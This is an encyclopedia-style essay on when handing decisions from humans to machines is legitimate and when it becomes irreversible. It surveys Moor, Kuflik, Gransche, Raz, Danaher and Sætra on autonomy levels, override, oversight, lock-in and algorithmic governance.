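# Handing control from humans to machines: when it is legitimate and when it becomes irreversible

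## What it means to hand control to a machine

Handing control to a machine means giving a device or computer program ongoing power to make decisions that people would otherwise make. The practice is old and mostly unremarkable. A thermostat determines when the boiler runs, an autopilot holds an aircraft on its heading, and computers close the Maeslant storm barrier in the Netherlands based on their own calculations. More recently, people have begun giving such power to AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser. Philosophers, engineers and lawyers have long asked what gives anyone the right to hand over control, and whether people can take it back later.

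Control passes to a machine only when the machine decides something that was still open, such as which road to take or who gets a loan. Automation is broader than that. A chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, *Automation* (2003), defines it as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. A washing machine fits that definition, but its owner still decides what to wash and when.

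### Ability and power

Whether a machine can decide anything is disputed. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher James Moor (1979) considered the objection that a computer makes decisions only in the way a tossed coin does. He granted that "making a decision" can mean merely arriving at a selection, as when someone picks a card in a card trick. But it can also include the work that leads to the selection, and he thought computers could make decisions in this sense too. His example was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which looks a few moves ahead and scores each resulting position with a polynomial whose terms stand for configurations of pieces and squares. Over many games, some of them against itself, the program adjusts the weights of the terms and tries new ones. It began as a poor player and eventually beat a human champion. Moor thought a system clearly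 makes a decision when it finds the available moves, compares them and picks one based on the comparison.

Moor distinguished the ability to decide from the power to decide, which requires being in the appropriate situation and having the authority. Many people may be able to make the decisions of a United States president, but only one person at a time has the power to make them, and that power comes from an election under the Constitution. Moor argued that people confuse ability with power when they object that a computer's users make the decisions. People can give this kind of power to a computer as well, and Moor wrote that "to delegate decision making power is to delegate control".

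A machine can have ability without power. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, recommended drugs for bacterial infections, and in a preliminary evaluation experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75 per cent of cases. It had considerable ability but no power, because it only advised physicians who asked. Moor also imagined a company spokesman who announces that a computer has decided on a 20 per cent layoff, when the computer has only worked out which fifth of the staff has the least seniority. The managers kept the power to decide and used the computer to hide that.

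Delegation is giving another person, body or machine the power to decide, on stated terms. A machine that decides for others also needs a mandate, meaning an authorisation by those entitled to give it. A driver can let software choose her own route home without anyone's permission, but a city needs authorisation to let software direct everyone's traffic.

### What "autonomous" means

Engineers call many such machines autonomous, which can be confusing because the word has older uses. In *Normgiving Technology?* (2024), the philosopher Bruno Gransche traces its history. In antiquity, autonomy was a state's right to make its own laws, free of foreign domination and of tyranny at home. Immanuel Kant applied the idea to persons in a way that lasted, and later writers extended it to machines.

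The ancient meaning survives as political autonomy, a community's power to make the rules it lives under. A single citizen can keep or break a law but cannot enact one alone. Personal autonomy is a person's capacity to decide and act on reasons and rules they accept as their own. On Gransche's account, people may take these rules from society or tradition, so long as they choose to acknowledge them as binding. Not every outside constraint takes away a person's autonomy. *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* (Laitinen and Sahlgren, 2021) contrasts restrictions on religious freedom, which are a grave matter, with having to stop at red lights, which is hardly a violation at all. How much a person may decide also varies with the setting. *Design for Human Autonomy* (van de Poel, Abou Eddahab-Burke and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the driving licence, which a person must earn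 before she is free to drive where she likes.

Machine autonomy is a much weaker notion. It is the ability to act without step-by-step human instruction, and it does not imply that the machine sets its own goals. Laitinen and Sahlgren call this capacity "functional autonomy" and attribute it to bees, buffaloes and robot vacuum cleaners.

Gransche argues that autonomy, when applied to machines, is a metaphor for a high level of automation. A car that was autonomous in the full human sense could refuse to go to Munich because it would rather rev its engine or take a break, which would make it useless. A so-called autonomous car takes Munich as given and selects the roads. Machine learning may let it revise its criteria, but only through a learning procedure that someone else laid down. Gransche and his colleagues separate three levels of control: normative (which purposes to pursue), strategic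 (which way to pursue them) and operational (how hard to brake, for example). People can hand strategic and operational control to a machine, but normative control stays with them.

For Gransche "deciding" is a metaphor too, so he and Moor disagree about whether the car decides on its route. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since the car takes the passenger down the selected road either way, and Moor also held that computers should never decide people's basic goals and values. But Moor's prohibition makes sense only if a computer could decide them, whereas Gransche thinks no present machine can and sets aside the question of future machines as speculative.

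The metaphor does more damage in another way, because people who think of a machine as self-governing may stop asking who wrote its rules and with what right. Gransche suspects that the rule-writers find this convenient. He also fears that people will come to understand their own autonomy on the model of the machine's. He bases this fear on a theory of how metaphors work, without observations of anyone's changing beliefs, so it remains a conjecture. But we don't need a theory to see that a route planner ranks roads by criteria someone chose, or to ask who put speed ahead of quiet streets.

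### Degrees of delegation

People can hand over more or less of a decision. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) introduced the classic scale, which has ten levels. At the lowest, a human works everything out and the computer only carries out the result. At the highest, the computer does the whole job if it decides the job should be done, and tells the human only if it decides to. For most purposes four degrees are enough. The table applies them to a drive across town, when the machine has found a faster route than the one the driver is on.

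| Degree | What happens | If the driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The machine advises | It displays the faster route, and the driver steers | She stays on her old route |
| The machine acts after approval | The car asks, and takes the new route once she agrees | The car stays on the old route |
| The machine acts unless vetoed | The car announces the change and makes it unless she objects | The car takes the new route |
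| The machine acts with no override | The car changes route | The car takes the new route, as it would have if she had objected |

The step from approval to veto is easy to overlook because the driver has a say in both cases. But if she is distracted and doesn't respond, a car that needs her approval keeps to the old route, while one that gives her only a veto treats her silence as consent and takes the new route.

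Moor thought it could be right to remove the veto as well. He imagined roads on which computers drive with far fewer deaths and injuries than people do, and on which the accident rate rises sharply whenever a human intervenes. He argued that these conditions would make a persuasive case for not letting humans override the computer. His argument depends on the accident figures, which he assumed for the example.

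*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role. It compares them using the same model, tools and request (explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States), changing only how the user and agent work together. An operator plans the research herself while the agent suggests search queries or completes her code. A collaborator edits the agent's plan and can take over its work at any time. A consultant can pause the agent and ask for changes, but may have no way to take over the work directly. The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck or needs permission for something risky. An observer can only monitor the agent, according to the interpretation in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme that uses these levels to sort companies' own agents by risk.

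Feng and colleagues argue from this that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Moor drew the same distinction earlier. A simple agent that runs unattended may have more power than a very capable one that must consult its user before each action.

Similar labels can mean opposite things on different scales. On one scale in the compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026), "AI as a consultant" means a program that contributes only when a human calls on it. On the scale of Feng and colleagues, the user is the consultant, so the program leads and the human advises. A single scale can also suggest that humans lose whatever control machines gain. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) separates the level of automation from the level of human control and urges designers to seek high levels of both. For example, a car might do all the steering while the driver forbids toll roads,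 caps the speed and keeps the power to stop the car at any moment.

### Handover and drift

These scales describe arrangements that someone designed, but people also come to rely on machines without arranging anything. Suppose the driver starts with a device that only advises. After a few years she follows it without looking at the map, and she can no longer cross the town unaided. The device is still officially an adviser, but in practice it picks the road unless she objects, and she has stopped objecting. She never chose this, and no terms govern it. Her lost knowledge of the streets is an example of deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice after a machine takes over the task.

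Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona (2025) acknowledge in *Safeguarding Autonomy* that nobody can fully control every part of their life, so giving up some control is not in itself a failure. They want to protect people's ability to decide when and in what form they give up autonomy, and they describe two ways of losing that ability. In passive over-reliance, people trust a system too much, or grow tired of managing it in detail, and let it act. In forced over-reliance, circumstances compel people to use a system, for instance because refusing would shut them out of social life.

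The driver who has grown lazy can, with some effort, start reading maps again, but a courier whose employer accepts only the route on the company's app cannot regain control by paying more attention. Her case shows that one system can be both a deliberate handover and an imposition, because the employer chose to delegate and set the terms, while the courier had no say.

### Taking control back

Overriding a machine means stopping or changing a single decision, while revoking its power means withdrawing its standing authority to decide. A driver overrides a navigation app by ignoring one turn and revokes its power by deleting it. A person can have one of these powers without the other. A courier may be free to refuse a particular turn although only her employer can abolish the app. Passengers in Moor's computer-driven cars cannot override anything, but a legislature that had permitted the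 cars could still ban them. Moor held that people have a continuing responsibility to ask how competent the computer is and why it is better to use it than a human.

That continuing check is called oversight. It means finding out whether the machine still does what people authorised it to do, and being able to act on the findings. Someone who can watch the machine but not change what it does is only monitoring it. The philosopher Arthur Kuflik treats oversight as a responsibility that people keep even when a computer makes the decisions.

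A right to revoke a machine's control may be of little use in practice if people depend on the machine or are locked into it. They depend on it when doing without it would cause serious loss. An ambulance service depends on its routing software, for example, if patients would wait dangerously long when it failed. This need not be a mistake, since the service also depends on its engines. Lock-in occurs when an alternative exists or could exist, but switching costs more than any party able to switch will bear. The ambulance service is dependent but not locked in if it can move to another supplier within a month. It is locked in if the hospitals' systems and the crews' radios work only with this software, and neither the service nor the government will pay to replace them. Lock-in is therefore partly a matter of budget and will, and a government that refuses to pay this year may do so after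 a scandal.

The point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer take control back without intolerable losses, whether or not anyone notices. For the ambulance service, it might be the day the last dispatcher who knew the streets by heart retires, even though nothing visible would change that day.

### Four questions for every case

1. Does anyone know that the machine decides well enough? Moor asked what a computer's competence consists in and also how someone has demonstrated it. Where a decision is plainly right or wrong, as in betting on horses, a long record can answer him. Where the standards are fuzzy, as in grading students, the justifications offered for each decision carry more of the weight.
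2. Who authorised the machine to decide, and with what right? In Gransche's terms, this includes asking who wrote the rules that it follows.
3. Who checks the machine, and could they notice a fault?
4. Can people take control back, and at what cost to whom?

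## Arguments about giving up one's own decisions

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that adults should be left alone in matters that mainly concern themselves, but he thought the law was right to refuse to enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery. He reasoned that we leave a man's choices alone out of regard for his liberty. A man who sells himself uses his liberty once and has none afterwards, so he can't appeal to liberty to defend the sale. Mill noticed that this reasoning applies well beyond slavery, but he limited it. Daily life constantly requires people to accept particular restrictions on their freedom, and he did not count that as giving up their freedom.

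In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), the American philosopher Gerald Dworkin described autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's own desires and either endorse them or try to change them. A smoker who wants a cigarette, for example, may also want to be rid of the craving. On this view, having fewer options does not in itself make a person less autonomous. A monk under a strict rule, or a recruit who takes orders, may have reflected on those limits and accepted them. Dworkin was prepared to call even someone who endorsed a slave's life autonomous, so any objection to that life would need some ground other than autonomy.

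### Binding oneself in advance

The usual example of autonomously accepting a limit is Homer's Ulysses. He wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. Medical ethicists call this kind of arrangement a Ulysses contract. A patient with a recurring mental illness, for instance, may agree while she is well to a treatment she expects to refuse during the next episode. Her later refusal may be sincere, and the doctor must then choose between her two statements. Dworkin's account seems to favour her earlier statement if the illness is producing the refusal, but it is less helpful if she has simply changed her mind.

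Ulysses had himself tied to the mast for his own purpose and for one stretch of sea, and he could expect his crew to untie him afterwards. The man in Mill's example who sells himself into slavery gives up everything, with no release date, to an owner who has other purposes. People can hand decisions to a machine on terms like either of these.

An alcohol lock prevents a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, this leaves the driver with hardly any choice. If she installs the lock because she knows she might try to drive after drinking, she has made a Ulysses contract, and the lock holds her to her earlier decision as Ulysses's crew held him to his. A court that orders a lock needs a different justification, because the driver did not choose to bind herself.

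Critics say that devices that enforce good behaviour deprive people of the ability and the right to decide for themselves, and that an action cannot be moral unless the person freely chooses it. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek replies that rules, norms and older artefacts already set conditions on what people can do, and that devices shape conduct without determining it. Some drivers, for example, have beaten the alcohol lock with an air pump. The comparison with older rules is fair, but the air pump example is an odd reply to the critics, because the driver is free only where the lock fails, and someone who wanted to bind herself would want a better lock.

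### How Moor tests competence

A person can wholeheartedly agree to let a machine decide and still have picked a bad machine, so Moor began with competence. He held that people can find out by gathering evidence how well a computer does any intellectual task, and that for most tasks nobody yet knew whether computers would ever match humans. He therefore disagreed with both enthusiasts and sceptics. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two pioneers of AI research, had claimed in 1958 that machines would in the "visible future" handle the same range of problems as the human mind. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought significant further progress extremely unlikely. Moor pointed to DENDRAL, a program that works out the structure of molecules from mass spectrometer data. It was comparable to the best human experts on certain families of molecules but performed like a novice or worse in most of chemistry.

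Moor asks for a broad track record. Samuel's checkers program had beaten a champion, but Moor wanted to see many games against varied opponents before he called it competent. Justifications, his other kind of evidence, matter where standards are fuzzy and when the record is missing or nobody trusts it. The medical program MYCIN contained more than 200 rules, each linking a set of conditions to a conclusion. It could display the rules behind a recommendation, so a physician could check its reasoning about her patient without knowing how it had done on others. This was possible because MYCIN displayed the same rules it used to reach the recommendation. A program that has only adjusted numerical weights, like Samuel's, offers much less reasoning to check, so people must judge it by its record.

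Inspecting the program provides further evidence, though Moor thought it unnecessary in principle, since people judge one another competent without looking inside each other's heads. In practice he found inspection useful because a program that performs well in general may contain hidden bugs. He saw little point in requiring the computer to decide the way humans do, and expected that any computer that surpassed humans would probably decide on a different basis.

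### Three rules Moor rejects and one he keeps

Competence alone does not settle whether a computer should decide. Moor considered three general rules that might protect people, and rejected all of them.

Moor considered the rule that computers should never make decisions that humans want to make. The rule has some appeal, since having a computer choose which shoe a person puts on first in the morning would be a meaningless intrusion, even if it chose well. But people may also want to make medical decisions, and Moor saw a powerful moral argument for letting a computer make them if its diagnoses and treatments saved many more lives.

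He also rejected the view that computers should never make decisions that humans make more competently. Some factory work or a long space voyage may be so boring or dangerous that it is better to accept somewhat worse decisions and spare people the job.

He thought the most reasonable rule was that computers should never make decisions humans cannot override. He rejected it using an imagined case in which computer-driven cars cause far fewer deaths than human drivers as long as nobody interferes.

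Instead of these rules, Moor proposed that people ask in each situation whether a computer or a human decision maker would better promote their values, considering the consequences as well as the computer's skill. His one fixed prohibition is that computers should never decide what people's basic goals and values are, or how to rank them. His examples include human life and happiness, less suffering, and the search for truth. People have no further goals by which to judge these values, so if a computer replaced them (by putting the welfare of computers above that of humans, say), nobody would have a standard left for judging the computer.

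Moor thought this prohibition would still leave many decisions to computers, because people rarely change their basic values. But the prohibition also covers priorities, which people have to set all the time. Suppose a drug would give a patient three more months and make most of them miserable. Someone has to rank longer life against less suffering, and both are on Moor's own list. A computer may estimate how long the patient would live and how much they would suffer, but under his rule the patient must do the ranking. The rule therefore excludes computers from some of the medical decisions Moor had granted them, and restricts them more than he supposed.

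### Weizenbaum's objection

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum thought it was a mistake to judge such matters by competence. He held that whatever intelligence a computer acquires must always be alien to authentic human concerns, and he compared computers to people who judge a culture they do not belong to. He granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and that some of these may be correct. But he argued that people ought not to give computers such tasks, because computers reach their decisions "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

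Moor replied that Weizenbaum had confused lack of information with lack of competence. A physician from outside a community may be better at treating its members than anyone within it, and a computer that never gets an infection may be very good at deciding how to treat one. Moor also found the word "bases" unclear. It could mean the computer's internal workings or the reasons it can give, and Weizenbaum had not shown that people must always reject either. A computer might conceivably support its rulings with detailed legal precedents and a superb theory of justice.

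This defeats the claim that computers are necessarily unfit to judge. A defendant may still have a complaint against a competent computer, because she may want a judge who can answer to her for the sentence. Moor left room for this when he allowed that there may be good reasons to deny outsiders power whatever their ability. He also gave no weight to "the computer says so" unless someone had rigorously tested the computer, and in a matter as contestable as sentencing he would have wanted to see the reasons too. That standard is harder to meet than it may look. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, judges in several US states have used risk scores in sentencing and parole decisions without fully understanding how the software calculated them, because the method was proprietary.

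### Kuflik's duty to review

Weckert's anthology *Computer Ethics* (2007) groups Moor's article with two later ones under the heading "What Computers Should Not Do". In one of these, *Computers in control* (1999), Kuflik grants for the sake of argument that computers can become more reliable than people, but still sets limits on handing control to them.

He concludes that people should use the computer's memory, speed and stamina to make up for their own weaknesses, but that they cannot fully escape their own fallibility, because fallible people build the computers. In his example, testers using valid input could follow only 500,000 of the 38 million possible paths through a 100-line module. Small software errors can also have very large effects. A single wrong character in a control program sent the rocket carrying the Mariner I spacecraft off course, and controllers had to destroy it. Having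 several teams write the same program separately helps less than one might hope, because programmers often make the same mistakes.

Kuflik thinks the problem gets worse when people lose touch with the experience that went into the program. He cites the engineer Henry Petroski on structural design. Engineers who worked out stresses by hand had time for only a limited number of calculations, so they built in a generous safety margin. Software lets engineers trim a structure to its minimum weight, and an engineer with no feel for that structure is unlikely to notice when the numbers are wrong.

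Kuflik's central conclusion is that people can reasonably defer to a better judge, human or machine, much as Joseph Raz's theory of authority allows. But they may never give up the responsibility to review, at least from time to time, whether the judge is doing what they authorised, and to withdraw the authority if it is not. Kuflik's model is a patient with a respected doctor. She follows his advice without checking every prescription, but she stays alert to obvious warning signs and stops if he turns up drunk and rambling. Every so often, she also carefully considers whether the arrangement still makes sense. Kuflik calls the belief that the greatest expert deserves unconditional obedience one of the oldest mistakes in philosophy, and traces it back at least to Plato's *Republic*.

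The duty stays with people because computers cannot take it on. A computer can be causally responsible for an outcome, as a storm is for a fallen tree, but a morally responsible agent can also be asked for her reasons, admit that they were not good enough, apologise and make amends. Moor agreed that the computers he discussed have no moral or legal responsibility, and remarked that one cannot sue them.

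### Cars that nobody may override

Kuflik doubts that he and Moor really disagree, since Moor also thinks people have a continuing responsibility to question the computer's competence. Moor's discussion of driverless cars is the obvious place to check whether they do.

Kuflik argues that a computer's better overall record does not alone justify banning people from overriding it. A computer may be more reliable than people on the whole and still fail badly in situations that people can recognise. If an airliner's computer approaches Los Angeles too low to clear the mountains, the pilots would be foolish to do nothing because the computer has the better record. Kuflik therefore distinguishes a general freedom to override, which a bored pilot might use to save a little fuel, from an override reserved for obvious emergencies.

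Whether drivers should give up the power to override their cars depends on how many crashes their overrides cause and how many they prevent. Suppose drivers try to override their cars 1,000 times a year. In 980 cases the car is driving safely, and one in ten of these overrides causes a crash, for a total of 98. In the other 20 the car is about to crash and the driver prevents it.

| Rule | Crashes a year |
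|---|---|
| Drivers may always override | 98 |
| Drivers may never override | 20 |
| An emergency override stops half the mistaken attempts | 49 |
| An emergency override stops 95 per cent of the mistaken attempts | about 5 |

As Moor said, the ban is much better than a general freedom to override. An emergency override is better than the ban only if it stops about four in five of the mistaken attempts while letting the warranted ones through. Kuflik would give it to trained people who confirm one another's perception before they act. Two pilots can do that, but a lone driver with a second to react can't. Moor may therefore well be right about cars by Kuflik's conditions, and Kuflik accepts that in rare cases it may be best to give up the power to override single decisions. He never accepts giving up the power to review and revoke the arrangement, but Moor's ban preserves both powers, since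 a legislature could still repeal the scheme.

That removes most of the conflict, but the power to repeal goes to someone other than the person who loses the override. Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023), in *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, separate three things that a driver's autonomy can mean: control over driving decisions such as speeding or overtaking, the freedom to pursue a good life through mobility, and a say in transport policy. They regard a speed control that nobody can override even in an emergency as a possible problem for the first kind. The second kind can favor full automation, because people whose disabilities keep them from driving would gain most from cars that need no driver. When these claims conflict, Santoni de Sio and Fossa look to collective decisions for a compromise, and they insist that the people affected have some power over those decisions. They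 recall citizens who could comment on the route of a new road but not on whether they needed one. The possibility of repeal therefore does little for passengers who cannot vote on the scheme.

Repealing the ban would also get harder over time. Moor bases his case for it on a comparison of outcomes with and without driver intervention. Once nobody may intervene, no new evidence of this kind can be collected, and a later review would have to rely on old figures about drivers who had practice. After thirty years hardly anyone may be able to drive, if the evidence that supervisors lose their skills applies here too. The philosopher John Danaher imagines that people might come to see human driving as morally equivalent to drink-driving. The legislature would keep its legal right to end the scheme, but it would have few drivers to replace the computers and little support for trying.

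It could guard against this by keeping some human drivers on the road, and Moor and Kuflik may disagree about doing so. On Moor's assumptions, those drivers would kill people whom the computers would not have killed. His instrumental test requires him to weigh these deaths against the value of an informed review, and if the deaths weighed more, he would have reason to accept weaker checks. Kuflik derives the duty to review from what it is to be a responsible agent, so for him even many deaths would not cancel it. He does not specify how often people must review or how good the evidence has to be, and depending on his answer, the disagreement could be much smaller.

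### Things worth doing oneself

Kuflik also concludes that it can matter how a result comes about, and through whom. He imagines a program that knows a person's friends and family, works out what each would most like for a birthday, then orders and pays for it. Each present would please, but the giver would have put almost no thought into it, and the thought is much of the point. Similarly, nobody is grateful when a computer finishes her crossword. Kuflik thinks these examples count against any theory that judges a good life only by how things turn out.

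Lenman (2001), in *On Becoming Redundant or What Computers Shouldn't Do*, extends the point from private pleasures to society. He argues that the value of many goods depends on how people produce them, and applies this to art, conversation and work. He thinks it may matter to people that other humans make what they enjoy and that they contribute something themselves. He adds that people have an interest in living in a society that includes all its members in such work. A worker whose employer has automated her job can't keep it by declining to use the computer, as a person can with a crossword.

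Moor's test could account for some of this, since people may list taking part among the values that computers should promote. He also warned that computers might dehumanise life, and Kuflik thinks he had something like the birthday present in mind. But Moor himself attributed the danger to pressures, such as economic incentives, that stop people from asking whether a computer should be deciding at all. He thought such pressures could also leave humans making decisions that computers should make.

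### Danaher's case for obsolescence

Lenman treats contributing to the needs of others as one of people's deepest needs. Danaher, in *Technological Change and Human Obsolescence*, thinks people might be better off without the demand to contribute. He defines obsolescence as a mismatch between what a person can do and what her society expects. When digital computers arrived, the people who did calculations for scientists and armies were as skilled as before, but the expected standard rose beyond their abilities. He doubts that machines could make humans obsolete at everything, because people keep finding new purposes and value some activities for their own sake. For example, people still work hard to get better at chess, though computers have long beaten humans at it.

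The philosopher Robert Sparrow warned that people who enhance their own bodies and minds would soon fall behind newer, better-enhanced people, and would suffer regret and anxiety about their status. Danaher replies that losing out to a machine differs from losing out to one's neighbours. Workers have reason to stand together if their factory closes because nobody needs its product, but reason to resent each other if the owner fires half of them for poor performance. That is plausible when a whole factory closes, but automation often takes only some of the jobs in a workplace, which may be closer to the case where half are fired.

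Danaher gives two reasons for welcoming obsolescence. The first is that it frees people from outside standards, some of which are bad and many of which they never chose. The eighteenth-century writer Madame de Lambert found that old age released women from "the tyranny of opinion", and Danaher thinks no longer having to be employable could free many workers in the same way. The second, practical reason is that if automation brings cheaper and better goods and its main harm is that people feel useless, a culture that doesn't measure people by their usefulness could have the goods without the harm.

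Danaher considers the case of Albert, who has wanted to be a surgeon since his teens and finishes twenty years of preparation just as a robot surpasses him. He concedes that this is bad for Albert, but suspects that Albert chose from the careers his society offered and learned from it that a career is the main route to fulfilment. In another culture, Albert might have built his life around something else. Danaher answers the worry that such a life would be hollow with Alasdair MacIntyre's theory that people develop virtues within particular practices. A chess player, for example, can become decisive and gracious without doing anything useful. MacIntyre also held that a practice must fit a person's life story and community, so Danaher thinks the whole culture would have to change.

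Someone in Albert's place might also want to cure people, and mastering chess would not satisfy that wish. Danaher and Lenman disagree about whether people would still have that kind of wish in a society that no longer demanded usefulness, and the question can't be tested because no such society exists. Danaher's argument also depends on society treating its obsolete members humanely, which he admits could be a big condition, and people whose work nobody needs can't strike for better treatment.

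Kuflik's duty to review is itself an outside demand to be useful, because someone has to know enough surgery to notice when the robot operates badly, whether or not she enjoys knowing it. Danaher's culture might still produce such people, as it would produce chess players, if surgery remained absorbing to learn. It seems less likely that enough volunteers would check drug-dosing software for enjoyment.

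## Arguments about who may hand over public decisions

A patient can agree to let software set her own drug dose. But when a welfare ministry lets software set housing payments, the ministry decides for every claimant, including those who object, and for the taxpayers who fund the scheme. No individual's consent can authorise this because, as Gransche notes, nobody can set rules for others without their recognition.

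The ministry could ask each claimant to agree. But someone who needs the money for this month's rent will accept almost any terms, so her agreement is weak evidence that the terms are fair. The ministry would also need a second system for people who refused. Sometimes individual consent makes no sense, since a city can't run one set of traffic lights for residents who trust the software and another for those who don't.

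Officials also have less freedom than private persons to choose the reasons for their decisions. The legal scholar Chesterman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, observes that a company may hire a man because his name is Jared, but his name should not affect whether he receives government benefits. An official who picks software to decide people's claims therefore owes them a justification.

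An authority is legitimate if it has the right to make binding decisions, and political theorists disagree about what gives it that right. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher distinguishes pure instrumentalists, who judge a procedure only by its results, from pure proceduralists, who judge it by features such as whether the people affected can understand it and contribute to it. Danaher argues that both matter. Considering only results could justify a court in treating witnesses cruelly whenever that made its verdicts more accurate, while considering only procedure would put a respectful process beyond criticism even if it clearly led to bad decisions.

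### Raz's test, applied to benefit payments

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of how authority can rest on better results in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that an authority is normally legitimate over a person if she would act better on the reasons she already has by following its directives than by relying on her own judgment. He added that this holds only where deciding correctly matters at least as much as deciding for oneself.

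Suppose a parliament has passed a law on housing support, and the ministry wants software to set each household's monthly payment. The official who handles the claims already has reasons to pay each household what the law grants it, to treat similar households alike, and to pay before the rent is due. The software has authority over her if she would do these things better by paying the amount it calculates than by working out her own.

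Whether she would is a question of evidence, and the answer may differ from one group of claimants to another. Imagine an audit with these results:

| Claimants | Software is right | Officials are right |
|---|---|---|
| Employees with steady wages | 97 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Self-employed people with irregular incomes | 75 per cent | 85 per cent |

If nine claimants in ten are employees, the software is right in about 95 per cent of all cases and the officials in about 90 per cent. By Raz's test, officials should defer to the software on employees' claims and keep deciding those of the self-employed, but a minister who saw only these averages would hand over every claim.

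On Raz's view, when the software does have authority, its directive should replace the official's weighing of the case. The software has already taken the household's rent into account, so an official who raises the payment because the rent looks high counts the rent twice. Raz's argument can allow an exception for clear mistakes, which the official can spot without redoing the calculation, such as a payment of nothing to a family of six with no income.

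Software that calculates benefits meets Raz's condition about deciding for oneself, because hardly anyone has a stake in doing that arithmetic herself. It would fail the condition if it went on to direct how families spend the money, because running a household is largely people's own business even when they do it badly. It is less clear whether software may decide how generous the support should be. No claimant is entitled to settle that alone, but a community may have reason to settle it for itself even if software would choose better. Raz framed the condition for individuals, and applying it to communities extends his theory, but political autonomy seems to require that extension.

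Raz's test also has trouble with experts whom nobody appointed. Suppose a software firm calculates housing payments exactly as well as the ministry and posts its results to every household. Nobody has to pay what the firm calculates. The philosopher David Estlund argued that a person may know better than others and still have no right to be their boss. Raz could reply that a political authority must also have the effective power to settle matters, which the firm lacks. But the firm would gain that power if every welfare office bought its program and stopped checking the results, and Raz's test would then give little reason to object.

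### Why accuracy may not be enough

Danaher uses the word "algocracy" for a system of governance in which algorithms organise the data behind decisions and thereby limit how people can take part in them. Such a system can arise without anyone seizing power. He argues that legitimate procedures must allow people to participate in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms reduces the scope for both. He concludes that this reliance threatens legitimacy, even if the decisions get better.

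Danaher illustrates the danger with Amazon's warehouses. A program assigns each arriving item to whatever shelf has space, so very different products end up side by side. This reduces waste and speeds up deliveries, and the workers know roughly why the company does it. But they can't find anything unless the program plots their route. Danaher fears that governments will adopt simple, useful systems one after another until citizens are in the same position in their dealings with the state.

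Danaher argues that when a program picks out the taxpayers most likely to be evading tax, the state respects people as moral equals only if they can examine and challenge the factors the program uses. Knowing what the program does is not enough, though they need not follow every line of code. Such scrutiny is difficult because companies and agencies keep their programs secret, programs that learn from data generate rules that even their programmers often can't explain, and many programs interact with one another. Human review is a limited remedy because only a few experts could carry it out. Courts and citizens would have to take the experts' word, so an expert elite would rule in place of the algorithms.

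Danaher regards the loss of understanding as a real drawback to weigh against the benefits of algorithms, but he doesn't conclude that governments should abandon them. Understaffed tax agencies could catch more evasion with them, and the legal scholar Tal Zarsky has argued that they may treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do.

How serious it is that people can't understand a decision depends on why understanding matters. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a reply to Danaher, argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only by leading to violations of people's rights or of obligations to them. That position is more convincing. A family that can't find out why the ministry refused its claim is wronged because it can't appeal properly, but nobody is wronged if the ministry uses an equally opaque program to forecast how many staff it needs in December.

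In *Artificial intelligence and democratic legitimacy*, Jebari, Hultin Rosenberg and Ludvig Beckman (2022) derive a similar demand from democratic theory. They argue that efficiency and accuracy are not enough for legitimacy. On the theory they use, officials and judges must serve the ends that the democratic lawmaker chose. Their reasons must fit those ends, and the public must be able to know those reasons, a requirement called publicity.

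A program can make accurate decisions for reasons the law does not recognize. Suppose the law supports households that cannot afford their rent, and a program detects that people who apply after midnight usually qualify. If it approves claims on that basis, it may pay the right households, but applying after midnight is not a legal reason to approve a claim. Jebari, Hultin Rosenberg and Beckman do not reject every use of such programs. They think it matters whether a program replaces decisions that previously had accessible reasons, and whether the institutions around it still supply such reasons.

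Chesterman sees a legitimacy gap when a public authority lets an algorithm decide about people's rights, because the authority's power requires a legitimate process as well as an efficient outcome. He separates this from the mainly practical problem of managing the risks of driverless cars, and from the moral question of whether an autonomous weapon should ever decide to kill. He warns that a computer's result can look so objective that the citizen ends up having to disprove it.

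Chesterman also draws a lesson from how states have dealt with private military contractors. In the Montreux Document of 2008, government experts affirmed that a state that hires such contractors keeps its obligations under international law and may not outsource certain activities at all. He infers that some functions are inherently governmental, so the state cannot transfer them to contractors or machines.

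### Sætra's case for rule by machine

In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, the political theorist Sætra (2020) argues that none of these objections is decisive. He starts from premises that a democrat could accept, namely that politics should first identify a society's fundamental values and that people should then adopt the policies that best serve them. He concludes that if AI becomes better than humans at finding and enacting such policies in some areas, it should have the power to do so there.

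Sætra did not think the AI of 2020 was good enough, so he sets the engineering aside and imagines a "magical decision box" of unknown origin that accepts goals and constraints and returns policies. In rigorous tests, the box has done much better than human experts and made no major errors, but nobody can work out how it reasons.

If a machine's housing policy would keep 10,000 more families a year in their homes, a citizen who rejects the machine for the sake of democracy has to explain to those families why her participation matters more than their eviction. Sætra doubts that she would give up much by accepting it, since bureaucrats already make most policy and few citizens take part. If machines did the technical work, politics would be about basic values, which people can debate without knowing the tax code. All citizens would be equally free to join that debate, but they would have no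 part in the technical decisions.

He adds that technology could widen participation. In the WeBuildAI project, people helped design the algorithm behind a food donation service, which made the service more efficient and, in their view, its outcomes fairer.

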